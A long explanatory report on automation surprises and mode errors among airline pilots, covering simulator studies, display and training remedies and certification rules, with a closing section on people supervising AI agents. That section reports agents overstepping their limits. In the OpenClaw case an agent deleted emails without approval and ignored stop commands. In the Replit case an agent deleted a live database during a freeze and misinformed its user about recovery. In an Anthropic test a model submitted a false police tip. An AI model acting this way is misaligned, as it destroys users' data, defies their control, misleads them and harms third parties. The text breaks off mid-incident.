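- switching off the autopilot and both flight directors
- retuning the navigation radio

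Three pilots knew all the ways to cancel the approach mode, and another three knew two. Seven could not give any method that worked. The remaining seven gave at least one correct method and at least one that would have failed. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button a second time would cancel the mode, and five thought that selecting another pitch mode would.

Those are reasonable guesses, because many devices work that way. The crew at Nagoya had a similar problem, since they could name go-around mode but did not know how to leave it. A pilot who tries the wrong button first may still find the right one, but a pilot avoiding a collision has little time for a second attempt.

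Sarter and Woods then switched off the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope pointer and the flight director bars disappeared from the main display, while the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. The only warning flag appeared on the standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to realise what had happened, although they were looking at the display. An aircraft on a normal approach takes about four minutes to reach the runway from 3,000 feet.

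The observer did not time these delays, so "several minutes" is an impression. Sarter and Woods report that 54% of the pilots knew what losing the signal would do at that height, and 15% knew that both autopilots would disconnect below 1,500 feet. Those percentages fit a group of 13 pilots, not 20, so some were probably never asked the follow-up questions. Still, the slow reactions are consistent with what happened on Flight 1951, where the crew also had to notice something missing.

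### What experience did and did not fix

Five of the six trainees entered a new target and then forgot to engage the mode that would use it, nine times in total. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made the same mistake, once each. In most of these cases the pilot forgot to engage LNAV or VNAV, possibly because pilots enter the targets for those modes on the keyboard unit but engage the modes on the mode control panel.

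Experience made a major difference to only three other tasks. One was predicting what happens when a pilot demands too steep a climb in vertical speed mode. Nine of the experienced pilots could do this, but none of the trainees could. The experienced pilots had no such advantage on the aborted takeoff or the other difficult probes. Pilots engage modes on every flight and see at once if nothing happens, but they may go years without aborting a takeoff at 40 knots.

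Even experienced pilots can make mistakes in a common operation. The pilot had to set a lower altitude before engaging approach mode, or the aircraft would stay level. Three trainees and five experienced pilots skipped this step and were surprised when the descent did not begin.

### Knowledge that pilots have but do not use

The three pilots who corrected themselves about the aborted takeoff evidently knew how the autothrottle worked, but they did not think of it until someone mentioned the autothrottle. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that a person can recite but does not apply when they are needed.

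The researchers' question contained the reminder. On a runway, a pilot who decides to stop sees an engine warning or an obstacle, and neither is obviously connected to a rule about 64 knots. The pilot must connect the rule to the situation beforehand, and a written exam on how the autothrottle works doesn't require that. The Asiana ground instructor's warning about HOLD may have failed for the same reason.

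Sarter and Woods judged that 13 of the 20 pilots did not understand the autothrottle's behaviour during takeoff at all. Only three had inert knowledge, meaning that they understood the behaviour but failed to use what they knew. The true number may be lower, because a pilot who is asked "would you also disconnect the autothrottle?" can guess that the answer should be yes.

The pilots also seemed unaware of how much they were missing. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this". In the surveys, only about a fifth of pilots agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots may be overconfident, and that surveys therefore understate the problem.

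They suggested that the gaps stay hidden partly because pilots rely on a few familiar methods and so seldom enter modes that would confuse them.

Comparing the surveys with the simulator results is a bit unfair to the pilots, because someone can understand every mode they use and still fail a quiz about rare conditions. But the aborted takeoff was not an obscure question for a working pilot, and 11 of the 20 pilots saw nothing wrong with their plan even after a strong hint.

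### A more independent aircraft

Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, studied the same subject on the Airbus A320, then among the most automated airliners, using a full-mission simulation, which reproduces a complete flight. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, but the pilots' part in them seemed to change, because pilots had more opportunities to intervene late, or not at all, when the system was doing something undesirable.

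Sarter and Woods thought the aircraft's greater autonomy and coupling might explain this. Greater autonomy creates more opportunities for errors of omission. In a coupled system, changing one component alters what another does. At Bangalore, one turn of a knob probably changed both the A320's vertical mode and what the autothrust did.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison with the 737 is indirect. The two experiments used different aircraft and kinds of simulator, so autonomy was not the only difference between them.

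### How often pilots look at the annunciator

Neither experiment's published findings settle whether a pilot who missed a mode change had looked at the annunciator. Eye trackers can help answer this, using cameras to follow a pilot's eyes and software to calculate which instrument the pilot is looking at.

Researchers from Boeing, the University of Illinois and NASA used an eye tracker in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described the study plan shortly after the last flight. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter as the second pilot. The events included a revised cruise altitude, which would prevent the aircraft from starting its programmed descent unless the pilot took an extra step.

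*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the FAA, reports that pilots spent 31% of their time looking at the main flight display but only 2.5% on the annunciator at the top of it. Dekker gives the figures that Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens published for mode changes. The last row of the table is a rough estimate for comparison.

| Type of mode change | Not looked at within 10 seconds | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
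|---|---|---|
| Selected by the pilot | 53% | 32% |
| Automatic, probably expected | 45% | 29% |
| Automatic, probably unexpected | 62% | 40% |
| If pilots glanced at random times | 54% | 29% |

The estimate starts from the pilots' average glance at the annunciator, which lasted 0.40 seconds. In an hour, 2.5% of the time is 90 seconds, enough for about 225 glances, or one every 16 seconds. If those glances came at random, the share of mode changes that went without one for *t* seconds would be

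*e*^(−*t*/16)

The estimate can't be exact, because pilots do not spread their glances evenly over a flight, but the measured figures are very close to it. The box around a new mode seems to have done very little to attract the pilots' attention. They looked sooner at changes they expected than at changes they did not, although the box was the same for both. This fits Sarter and Woods's view that expectations guide monitoring.

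The calculation also makes the 2.5% look less like neglect. Reading a few letters takes less time than judging a speed or a height. A glance every 16 seconds is fairly frequent, but the glances often came at the wrong time.

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) tracked the eyes of both pilots in a simulator with Boeing 737 displays. Twelve professional pilots flew a total of twelve one-hour flights from Amsterdam to London, each ending with a glideslope fault that forced a go-around. According to Sarter, the pilots looked at 47% of mode changes within ten seconds, looked at another 13% in the following ten, and never checked the remaining 40%. Whether a pilot or the system had made the change had no significant effect.

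Dekker's claim that the crews never saw two in five changes is probably an overstatement. The pilot flying checked 56% of the changes and the other pilot checked 65%, so both pilots can have missed at most 35%. Dekker's figure looks like an average of the two pilots' miss rates. If their misses were independent, both would have missed only about 15% of the changes.

Having a second pilot helps less if the one who notices a mode change doesn't mention it. The airline's procedure was to look at the annunciator and then call out the new mode, but crews did both in that order only 29 times. That is at most 7% of the mode changes, which Dekker counts as 512 and Sarter as 418. During the go-arounds, when modes were changing quickly, only one pilot in the experiment called out a mode.

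Goteman and Dekker (2007) found much better compliance on 19 other flights, where crews omitted about 15% of mode call-outs, but under high workload they omitted 21 of 40. The crews did not make the missing calls later, and their conversations with air traffic control did not suffer. They seem to have treated mode call-outs as if they could wait, which weakens the call-out rule that the airline in the Renmark incident had adopted.

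Dill and Young (2015) recorded more attention to the annunciator in a NASA simulator. Ten crews flew a mix of 40 approach scenarios, many with bad weather or equipment faults. At least one pilot was looking at the annunciator about 12% of the time. The pilot monitoring looked at it every 4.1 seconds on average, and the pilot flying every 9.5 seconds. The result doesn't contradict the 747-400 figures, because modes change often on approach and the 12% combines two pilots' glances. But it does show that pilots can give the annunciator more than 2.5% of their attention.

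### Looking without taking it in

The 747-400 experiment also tested whether pilots who looked at a wrong mode would realise that it was wrong. Three times during the flight, the researchers made the annunciator show a pitch or autothrottle mode that did not belong in that phase of flight. Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the wrong mode each time, for a total of more than 30 occasions, but a pilot noticed that something was wrong on only one of them.

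This is the strongest evidence in these studies that looking at a display is not enough to notice an error on it. But the false modes changed only the display, and the aircraft kept flying correctly, so a pilot who checked the speed and height would have found nothing wrong. The researchers also relied on pilots' behaviour to judge what they had noticed, and a pilot may have seen the odd label, put it down to the simulator and kept quiet. That seems unlikely to explain all but one of the cases.

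Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during flights in a 747-400 desktop simulator and asked what the instruments had been showing. The pilots recalled altitude, airspeed and engine power well. They could often say that some mode was engaged but not which one, and they did worst with the variants of VNAV. They had tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the indications they remembered.

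Pilots' gaze does not always match their attention. Their minds wander while their eyes stay on an instrument, and they can notice movement at the edge of their vision without a glance that an eye tracker would record. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* adds that pilots usually have a strong expectation of what an instrument will show when they look at it. This expectation speeds up reading and, if correct, can help them spot a value that doesn't fit. Without a clear expectation, they may simply accept the label shown.

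An experiment by Zaal and colleagues (2021) supports the idea that pilots need knowledge to direct their gaze usefully. Nineteen first officers monitored another pilot's flying and had to make sure the aircraft met altitude restrictions and extended its flaps on time. Those who succeeded moved their attention to whichever display mattered for the current task, while those who failed showed no clear shift from one task to the next.

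### Keeping track by other cues

Pilots look at the annunciator so little that they must be following the automation in some other way. In two small experiments in an Airbus A340 simulator, Huettig and colleagues (1999) found that the pilot flying spent only 4.7% of the time looking at the annunciator. These pilots mostly watched the aircraft's speed, height and attitude, which would show them what the automation was doing to the aircraft. Björklund and colleagues found that crews also relied heavily on the mode control panel, where they could see the targets they had dialled in.

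Both habits make sense. A pilot learns more about the flight from seeing the height fall steadily towards 5,000 feet than from the letters MCP SPD, which have to be interpreted. When making a change, the pilot is already looking at the panel and has a hand on it. On an ordinary flight these cues agree with the annunciator, so a pilot loses nothing by ignoring it.

The control panel and the aircraft's behaviour are less useful when the automation is about to do something the crew don't expect. The panel shows what the pilot selected, but the system may be following a different target. The aircraft's behaviour reveals a wrong mode only once it differs from what the crew expect, which on Flight 1951 left little time to recover.

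Speed and height readings can also be false. Van Dijk and colleagues (2011) gave six A320 crews a fault in which the captain's and first officer's speed displays slowly drifted apart. Crews who spent more time comparing the two displays found the fault sooner. Reading the annunciator more carefully would not have replaced this comparison, which checks the data (the *s* in the notation).

### Missing knowledge or a missed display

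After the crash of Flight 1951, nobody could establish whether the pilots had read RETARD on the annunciator or had understood what it implied. In a simulator, researchers can test reading and understanding separately by asking a pilot to predict the next mode, using an eye tracker to check whether the pilot looks at the annunciator when the mode appears, and then watching what the pilot does. The 747-400 experiment combined eye tracking with a test of each pilot's mental model after the flight, so it was better able to distinguish modes that pilots missed from modes they misunderstood than an experiment that used only questions or only eye tracking.

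The samples are small. If the 20 pilots in the 737 experiment had been a random sample, their 16 wrong answers would be consistent with a true share of about 58% to 92%. They were volunteers, so even that range may be too narrow. The result is good evidence that the misunderstanding was common among such pilots, but it gives a poor estimate of the share who had it.

Sarter and Woods also chose situations that they expected to cause trouble. This was the right way to find gaps that ordinary flights seldom expose, but the error rates apply to those situations and not to flying in general. Some of the situations, such as having to leave approach mode in a hurry, may never arise for a given pilot.

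Pilots in a simulator also expect something to happen, which can change where they look. Van de Merwe and colleagues (2012) paused a flight and told A320 pilots that a malfunction would follow. Before the warning, the pilots looked mainly at the flight and navigation displays. Afterwards, they concentrated on the screen showing the condition of the aircraft's systems. Most experimenters don't announce a fault, but a pilot wearing an eye tracker can guess that one is coming. Crews on a quiet night flight may therefore miss more than the pilots in these experiments did.

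The experiments could also make pilots look worse than they are, because the person in the second seat of the 737 and 747-400 simulators worked for the researchers and was not there to catch mistakes. On airline flights, a colleague sometimes catches them, as the Brazilian pilots reported.

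## Tests of better displays, training and rules

Pilots who miss a mode change need a different remedy from pilots who notice it but misunderstand it. A signal that attracts attention won't help a pilot understand the new mode, and a clearer label helps only if the pilot reads it.

The existing display could be much better. Rosenkrans cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered uncommanded changes of vertical mode. The annunciator showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

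### Labels that name the aim

On the MD-11 airliner, the annunciator shows how the automation is controlling the aircraft. During a descent, PITCH means that the automation is holding the speed by adjusting pitch, and IDLE means that the engines are at idle. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, point out that the same two labels cover more than three different behaviours. They designed labels that show the automation's goal.

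| Situation | What the automation does | Existing labels | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft had to fly past its planned descent point | Speeds up in the descent to get back to the planned path quickly | PITCH, IDLE | LATE DESCENT |
| The planned path is too steep for the planned speed | Holds the speed and waits for the path to become shallower | PITCH, IDLE | DESCENT OVERSPEED |

With the existing labels, pilots can tell these two descents apart only by the speed target. The difference matters because an aircraft in a late descent is more likely to miss an altitude restriction.

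Feary and colleagues tested the labels with 27 MD-11 pilots, randomly assigned to three groups. The baseline group used the existing display without extra training. The second group also used the existing display but spent about two hours the night before with a computer tutor on vertical navigation. The third group used the same tutor and flew with the new labels.

Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle. The researchers paused the simulation at eight points and asked what the aircraft was doing, what it would do next and which targets it was using. The pilots also predicted what the annunciator would display after the next event by setting a device like a slide rule.

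| Correct answers | Baseline | Tutor | Tutor and new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next annunciator display | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Current situation, overall | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Current behaviour | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| Next situation, overall | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Next altitude target | 64% | 79% | 96% |

The pilots with the new labels did significantly better than the baseline group at predicting the next display and describing the current situation. They did so despite averaging only 604 hours on the MD-11, compared with 1,672 for the baseline group. The tutor alone made no significant difference. (Feary and colleagues write that the tutor group outscored the baseline group on every measure, but their own figures show it slightly behind on the next situation overall.)

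The comparison also favoured the new labels in two ways. To predict the next display, pilots in the third group had to choose one phrase for the aircraft's behaviour, while the others had to work out two separate modes. The quiz used the same phrases as the new display, so the other pilots had to translate from their own labels. Feary and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The result is good evidence that the labels helped pilots answer questions about the automation, but weaker evidence that they would prevent a surprise on a busy flight.

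The new labels no longer showed whether pitch or thrust was controlling the speed, and several pilots were uncomfortable without this information. The accidents at Amsterdam and San Francisco suggest their concern was justified, because both crews needed to realise that nothing was holding their speed. Feary and colleagues thought that a later version could restore the information with a small change to the layout.

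The experiment kept the automation on the programmed route for as long as possible. Feary and colleagues noted that pilots have more trouble when they combine the route with dialled modes, which the new labels did not yet cover.

### Showing where the aircraft will go

A pilot's map shows the route from above, so it does not show whether a descent is too steep. A vertical situation display adds a side view that plots height against distance. At Strasbourg, a side view that included the selected path would have shown a much steeper descent than the one the captain had briefed.

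In *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, Vakil (1996) tested a side view of the flight path with airline pilots in simulated flights that included known mode problems. The display had a significant effect in only some types of scenario. This is reasonable, because a side view can show a bad path but will not necessarily reveal that the speed protection is off.

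*Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State* describes a system from NASA's Langley Research Center that goes further. It computes the aircraft's path for the next five minutes from the automation's current state and settings, and draws it for the crew. In the notation used earlier, the computer applies the rules *T* and the effects *E* repeatedly, so the pilot can see what a mode change will do without remembering the rule behind it.

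A predictive display can be wrong when its inputs are out of date. If a controller has just issued a new altitude and the crew have not entered it, the display will show a descent they no longer intend to fly. Predictions that look further ahead are also more likely to be wrong, because the wind may change or the controller may give a new instruction. *Simulation Study of Technology for Predicted Flight Deck Alerting of Energy* (2020), which tested a related NASA system that warned of future problems with speed or height, found that uncertain inputs and the length of the forecast could contribute to confusion.

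Clutter is another problem. In the review *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (2021), Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues found that existing mode displays were often simple and sometimes outdated, but hard to expand without overloading the user. They considered prediction promising because it might reduce the need for separate mode indicators. This would reduce clutter only if designers removed something when they added the prediction.

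### Signals that do not need a direct look

A pilot has to look straight at the annunciator to read it, but can notice movement or a change in brightness at the edge of vision. In *Peripheral visual feedback* (2001), Nikolic and Sarter used this ability to signal uncommanded mode changes. They compared the normal annunciator with a more conspicuous version and with a coloured strip along the bottom of the screens. Pilots detected more changes and responded faster with both alternatives, without interference with their other visual tasks.

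Sklar and Sarter tried vibration instead. They had three groups, totaling 21 flight instructors, fly a desktop simulator of a modern airliner. One group had the normal visual indication, another felt a vibration on the wrist, and the third had both. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), the visual group detected 83% of the changes, while both vibration groups detected nearly all of them. Pilots with the wrist device usually responded about a second sooner, and for one type of event they took about two seconds instead of five.

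Vibration had its greatest advantage over peripheral visual signals when the pilots were busiest. Sarter reports in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that pilots who were also managing the automation detected almost every vibration but missed many of the visual signals. In a follow-up experiment, the visual signals became less effective against a moving background of similar colours, which is typical of a modern cockpit.

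The signals could also show which of two kinds of mode change had occurred. The visual displays used a different colour for each kind, and pilots confused them only once in 576 changes. The wrist device vibrated on the inner or outer side of the wrist, and pilots misinterpreted seven of 168 changes, or about 4%. Two categories cannot cover all the modes on an airliner, so a pilot would still have to read the annunciator.

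These experiments provide the clearest evidence that a different signal can help pilots notice a mode change. However, the instructors averaged only a little over 600 flying hours, and the researchers had told them to watch for changes. The instructors also sometimes missed a vibration on an arm that was busy with the controls, and an aircraft's natural vibration could hide the signal too.

Frequent true alerts would be a bigger problem than false ones. The simulated flights from Amsterdam to London described in the previous section had about 35 to 43 mode changes an hour. A device that signalled them all would vibrate roughly every minute and a half, and pilots might learn to ignore it. Signalling only uncommanded changes would reduce the number of alerts, but some would still be for routine changes such as levelling off.

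A signal of this kind would probably have helped the 737 crew whose autopilot dropped their selected heading after the plane flew through another aircraft's wake. It would have done less for the crew of Flight 1951, where RETARD appeared a second after they selected vertical speed, when they were already expecting a mode change. The crew near Renmark needed a reminder to return to VNAV, but there was no mode change to trigger one.

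### Warning of a likely surprise

A warning system could instead look for conflicts between the active mode and what the aircraft is doing. In 2003, a US aviation safety team recommended that new aircraft at least alert the crew when a selected mode did not suit the aircraft's speed and height. Incident reports give some idea of how much an early warning might help. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) analysed 234 reports from 2012 in which the automation had surprised the crew. In 149 of them (64%), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing.

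A broader system would try to predict when a crew is about to be surprised, whatever the cause. Decision Research describes a project to develop prototypes that address two main causes: a faulty mental model and a lack of information about the automation's state. It argues that the two need different detection methods. A computer can check the automation's state relatively easily, but to recognise a faulty mental model it needs some estimate of what the pilot expects.

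Because surprises are rare, even an accurate detector could produce mostly false warnings. Take the earlier example of a pilot who flies 400 flights a year and has three surprises. A detector that caught 90% of the surprises and gave a false warning on 2% of the other flights would produce, in a year,

0.9 × 3 ≈ 2.7 correct warnings

0.02 × 397 ≈ 7.9 false warnings

Only about a quarter of the warnings would be correct. The performance figures are invented, but they illustrate why a detector needs a very low rate of false warnings before crews will trust it. Designers have removed useful signals because they were a nuisance, including the audible warning of automatic trim on the A300 at Nagoya.

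Uncertain warnings can be more useful if they show how likely the problem is. Sarter describes a 1988 design that showed operators whether a problem was possible, probable or certain. When workload was high, this helped them more than an ordinary alarm did in deciding whether to interrupt what they were doing.

### Teaching how the automation works

Many pilots want more training on the automation. Before their experiment, Feary and colleagues surveyed MD-11 pilots at Federal Express, and only 23% thought they needed no further training in interpreting the annunciator. Researchers had identified 289 rules by which the MD-11's vertical guidance selected modes and targets. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) reports that the training material documented fewer than half of them.

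Airlines have often responded to this complexity by teaching pilots a small set of procedures and telling them to keep to those. Mauro and colleagues argue that such training fails when a situation does not match a procedure, and they propose teaching pilots how each mode works instead. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, similarly suggested in 1992 that a general framework would help pilots remember individual facts and could shorten training.

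The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Mauro and colleagues found that the source of pilots' automation training did not predict how well they explained surprises. This suggests that existing courses leave gaps, but it does not show that a course on principles would fill them. Feary and colleagues' tutor was a more direct test. It made no significant difference by itself, but the experiment had so few pilots that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

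Pilots may also know a rule but fail to use it when they need it, a problem called inert knowledge. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes a web-based trainer that addresses this problem by presenting the rules as responses to situations.

In one exercise, the aircraft is level at 5,000 feet and a controller clears it to 6,000. The pilot must choose the right action on the control panel, predict the new labels on the annunciator and state what the autopilot will then be set to do. The tutor corrects mistakes immediately. Early in the course, it also labels each knob with its current effect. These labels change as the aircraft nears its target altitude, because turning the vertical speed wheel then cancels the altitude capture instead of only changing the rate of climb. The labels gradually disappear as the pilot improves.

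Sherry and colleagues derived the exercises from the autopilot's software, so the tutor can cover rare cases that a manual might leave out. The method is promising, but their paper gives no evidence that it works better than the usual manuals. They planned to compare pilots who used the tutor with pilots who studied the manuals.

Call-outs are a cheaper remedy because an airline can introduce them without buying equipment. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends that crews announce all mode changes. According to Rosenkrans, a US airline association gave slightly different advice in 1998, telling pilots to scan the annunciator deliberately at other times too.

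The experiments in the previous section measured whether crews made call-outs but did not test whether the call-outs prevented errors. A call-out may help the second pilot catch an unexpected mode, but crews omit many call-outs under high workload, when they most need help.

### Fewer modes

With fewer modes, pilots would have less to learn and fewer ways to make mistakes. Boeing researchers designed a system with seven modes, compared with about 25 on a typical airliner. Rosenkrans reports that approaches, landings, go-arounds and taxiing used the same modes and controls as the rest of the flight. Labels such as CLIMB or LEFT TURN described what the aircraft was doing, and a preview line showed the effect of a new target.

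Designers must simplify the behaviour as well as the labels. If they merged labels without merging the rules behind them, more labels would cover more than one behaviour, as RETARD does on the 737.

Software can help find such problems before an aircraft flies. Researchers from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins described a simplified flight guidance system mathematically, then used a computer to search combinations of modes and inputs. Rosenkrans reports that they found hidden modes, ignored inputs and unexpected ways of entering or leaving unusual modes. The method can reveal a confusing rule, but it takes tests with pilots to show how often the rule would confuse them.

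Mumaw (2021) writes in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* that a handful of redesigned interfaces reduced or removed pilots' confusion and errors, but that the newest airliners had changed little. He blames commercial pressures, including the cost of training, the risk of delayed or difficult certification, and the wish to preserve a common type rating. A common type rating lets pilots fly several versions of an aircraft with limited extra training, so a manufacturer that changes the interface may make its new aircraft less attractive to existing customers.

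There are also operational reasons. Aviation Today points out that a cockpit doesn't have room for a separate control for every function, so some controls must do several jobs. Mauro and colleagues argue that the automation cannot become much simpler because it has to cope with complicated traffic, weather and routes. The seven-mode design suggests that this argument goes too far, since a computer can handle a complicated flight without requiring the pilot to learn a separate mode for every case.

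As an alternative, Mumaw proposes an "interpreter" display that airlines could add to existing cockpits. It would use simple graphics to show what the automation is doing and will do next, without changing the modes. This is a compromise because it adds another display to explain a system that a better design could have made clearer.

Air traffic control could also simplify pilots' work. Trippe and Mauro identified the trigger in 213 of their incidents. In 73 (34%), the pilots had made a mistake while trying to follow a controller's instruction. Trippe and Mauro suggest redesigning arrival and approach procedures so that crews need to reprogram the automation less often. That could prevent some surprises, but another 24% of the incidents began with an apparent problem in the automation or another aircraft system.

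### What regulators recommended and required

After the Nagoya crash, the FAA set up a team to study how crews interacted with automated cockpits. The team's 1996 report made 51 recommendations on design, training and regulation. In 2013, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group updated that work with 18 more. It recommended better training and procedures for mode awareness in the short term, and fewer, simpler modes with better feedback in the long term. The recommendations in both reports were not binding on manufacturers or airlines.

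Two certification rules did impose requirements on new designs.

| Rule | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 25.1329 | 2006 in the United States | Autopilots, flight directors and autothrottles |
| 25.1302 | 2007 in Europe, 2013 in the United States | All equipment the crew use in flight |

The 2006 amendment to 25.1329 was the first since 1964. In an accompanying circular, the FAA asks manufacturers to avoid known sources of confusion, such as speed and heading knobs that feel alike. It also suggests the warning that Norman wanted after the 1987 fuel leak, which would alert pilots when the autopilot is holding a sustained correction, for instance because of a fuel imbalance.

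The circular's suggestion to box or flash a new mode for about ten seconds is less convincing. The aircraft at Strasbourg and San Francisco already did this, and Boeing's research had found that pilots often missed changes marked with a box. Vibration had appeared more effective in experiments several years before the circular.

Rule 25.1302 deals more directly with crew error. Equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously where it matters to the crew's tasks, and its design must let them intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help crews detect and recover from the kinds of error a manufacturer can reasonably expect in service. This shifts some responsibility from the pilot to the designer. But "as far as practicable" is open to interpretation, and the rule does not require airlines to refit aircraft already flying.

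In 2022, the FAA published a circular on flight path management to follow up on several of the 2013 recommendations. It advises airlines to train pilots to control and monitor the aircraft's path and energy at every level of automation, from manual flying to the programmed route. The circular is guidance, so airlines can choose another approach.

There is little evidence about the effects of these measures. The 2013 report found that mode errors were still a factor in accidents and incidents, but most of its data came from before the 2006 rule or from older aircraft. Mumaw's statement that the newest interfaces had changed little by 2021 is more informative, because it suggests that the rules had not forced the redesign researchers wanted, although they may have prevented some new faults. A comparison of mode errors on aircraft certified before and after the rules would be better evidence,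 if it accounted for differences in routes, training and pilots' experience.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law, but requires lawmakers to take its standards for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules for AI. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed standards for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers human factors as well as software reliability. However, the autopilots and autothrottles in this history follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, so the proposed standards would not require manufacturers to make those rules easier to understand.

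## Incidents and studies of people supervising AI agents

People who supervise AI agents can be surprised for some of the same reasons as pilots, and for some new ones. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as files, browsers or code. Engineers write an autopilot's mode rules by hand, so a patient pilot could in principle learn them all. An agent has no such set of rules, and its behaviour depends instead on its training and on the text it is working from, which grows and changes during the task.

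### How an agent works through a task

A language model takes in text and generates more text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to a program that can act on its output. The user describes a task, and the model generates either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as an inbox search. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then generates the next step from the longer text, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops the loop.

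Some products show the user every command, some ask for approval before certain steps, and some show little more than a summary at the end. An agent can therefore take many steps between two moments when the user looks. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes a former OpenAI engineer's warning that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors were independent and nothing corrected them, the chance of a run without any error would be

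0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Agents can correct some of their own errors, so the real figure may be better, but small error rates add up when nobody checks between steps.

Three settings can change what an agent does with the same request.

| Setting | What it determines | A mistake the user can make |
|---|---|---|
| Permission level | Which actions the agent can take without asking | Expecting it to ask first |
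| Available tools | Which files, accounts and systems it can reach | Thinking it is working on a copy, or offline |
| Working memory | Which instructions and results the model still has to work from | Thinking an early instruction still applies |

A model's working memory holds only a limited amount of text. When a long task approaches the limit, many agents replace the earlier text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction that the program doesn't store elsewhere, the instruction stops affecting what the model does.

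In the notation used for aircraft, all three settings belong to *m*, because they change *E*(*m*, *a*), the effect of the same message from the user. Compaction also resembles an uncommanded mode change, since the system does it by its own rules. But an airliner has about 25 named modes, while compaction can produce any number of different summaries. Even a user who had read all the text in the model's working memory could not work out *E* with certainty, because nobody wrote it down and the model may respond differently to the same text each time.

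### OpenClaw, 2026: an instruction lost in a summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. After it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, she gave it access to her real one. Her instruction, quoted on a programmer's weblog (Willison, 2026), was to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to".

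Yue expected the agent to wait for her approval. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent began trashing and archiving hundreds of emails without first showing her a plan. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, she asked what was going on and then told it three times to stop, but the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

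The chat showed the commands as the agent ran them. One included a comment that it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue could therefore see what the agent was doing, but nothing in the visible messages showed that the agent had lost her instruction.

Yue said the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary dropped her instruction. This fits the agent working for weeks on a small inbox and then failing on a large one, but it leaves two things open. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted all the instructions she could find telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop. The program may have held her messages until the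 agent finished what it was doing, but her posts don't establish this.

Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. "Entire" is probably an overstatement, because the command in the chat excluded recent messages and those on the keep list.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", which seems harsh. Trying the agent on a test inbox first was sensible, but that inbox was too small to trigger the fault. Pilots have the same difficulty with automation that works well on routine flights.

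### Replit, 2025: a freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from ordinary-language requests. He had declared a "code and action freeze". According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), his instructions were not to change any code without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that during the freeze, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

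Lemkin expected the freeze to prevent changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that an agent working in development, where programmers try things out, had deleted data from production, which holds the live data, and that this "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development and production databases and started work on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing the code. These remedies suggest that the freeze had been only an instruction in the conversation and that nothing in the software stopped the agent from deleting live data.

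Yue's instruction was apparently lost from the agent's working memory, but there is no evidence that Lemkin's was. When Lemkin questioned the agent afterwards, it acknowledged breaking the freeze, although his questions may have supplied that information. Public accounts do not establish why his instruction failed to prevent the deletion. NDTV reports that Masad promised a postmortem to find out exactly what had happened.

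Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete. When he asked the agent about restoring the data, it misinformed him again, saying he could not because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces his later post, which reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which stated that a rollback included database changes.

### Anthropic, 2026: a police form in an automated test

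On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, generated and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form and submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which included "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

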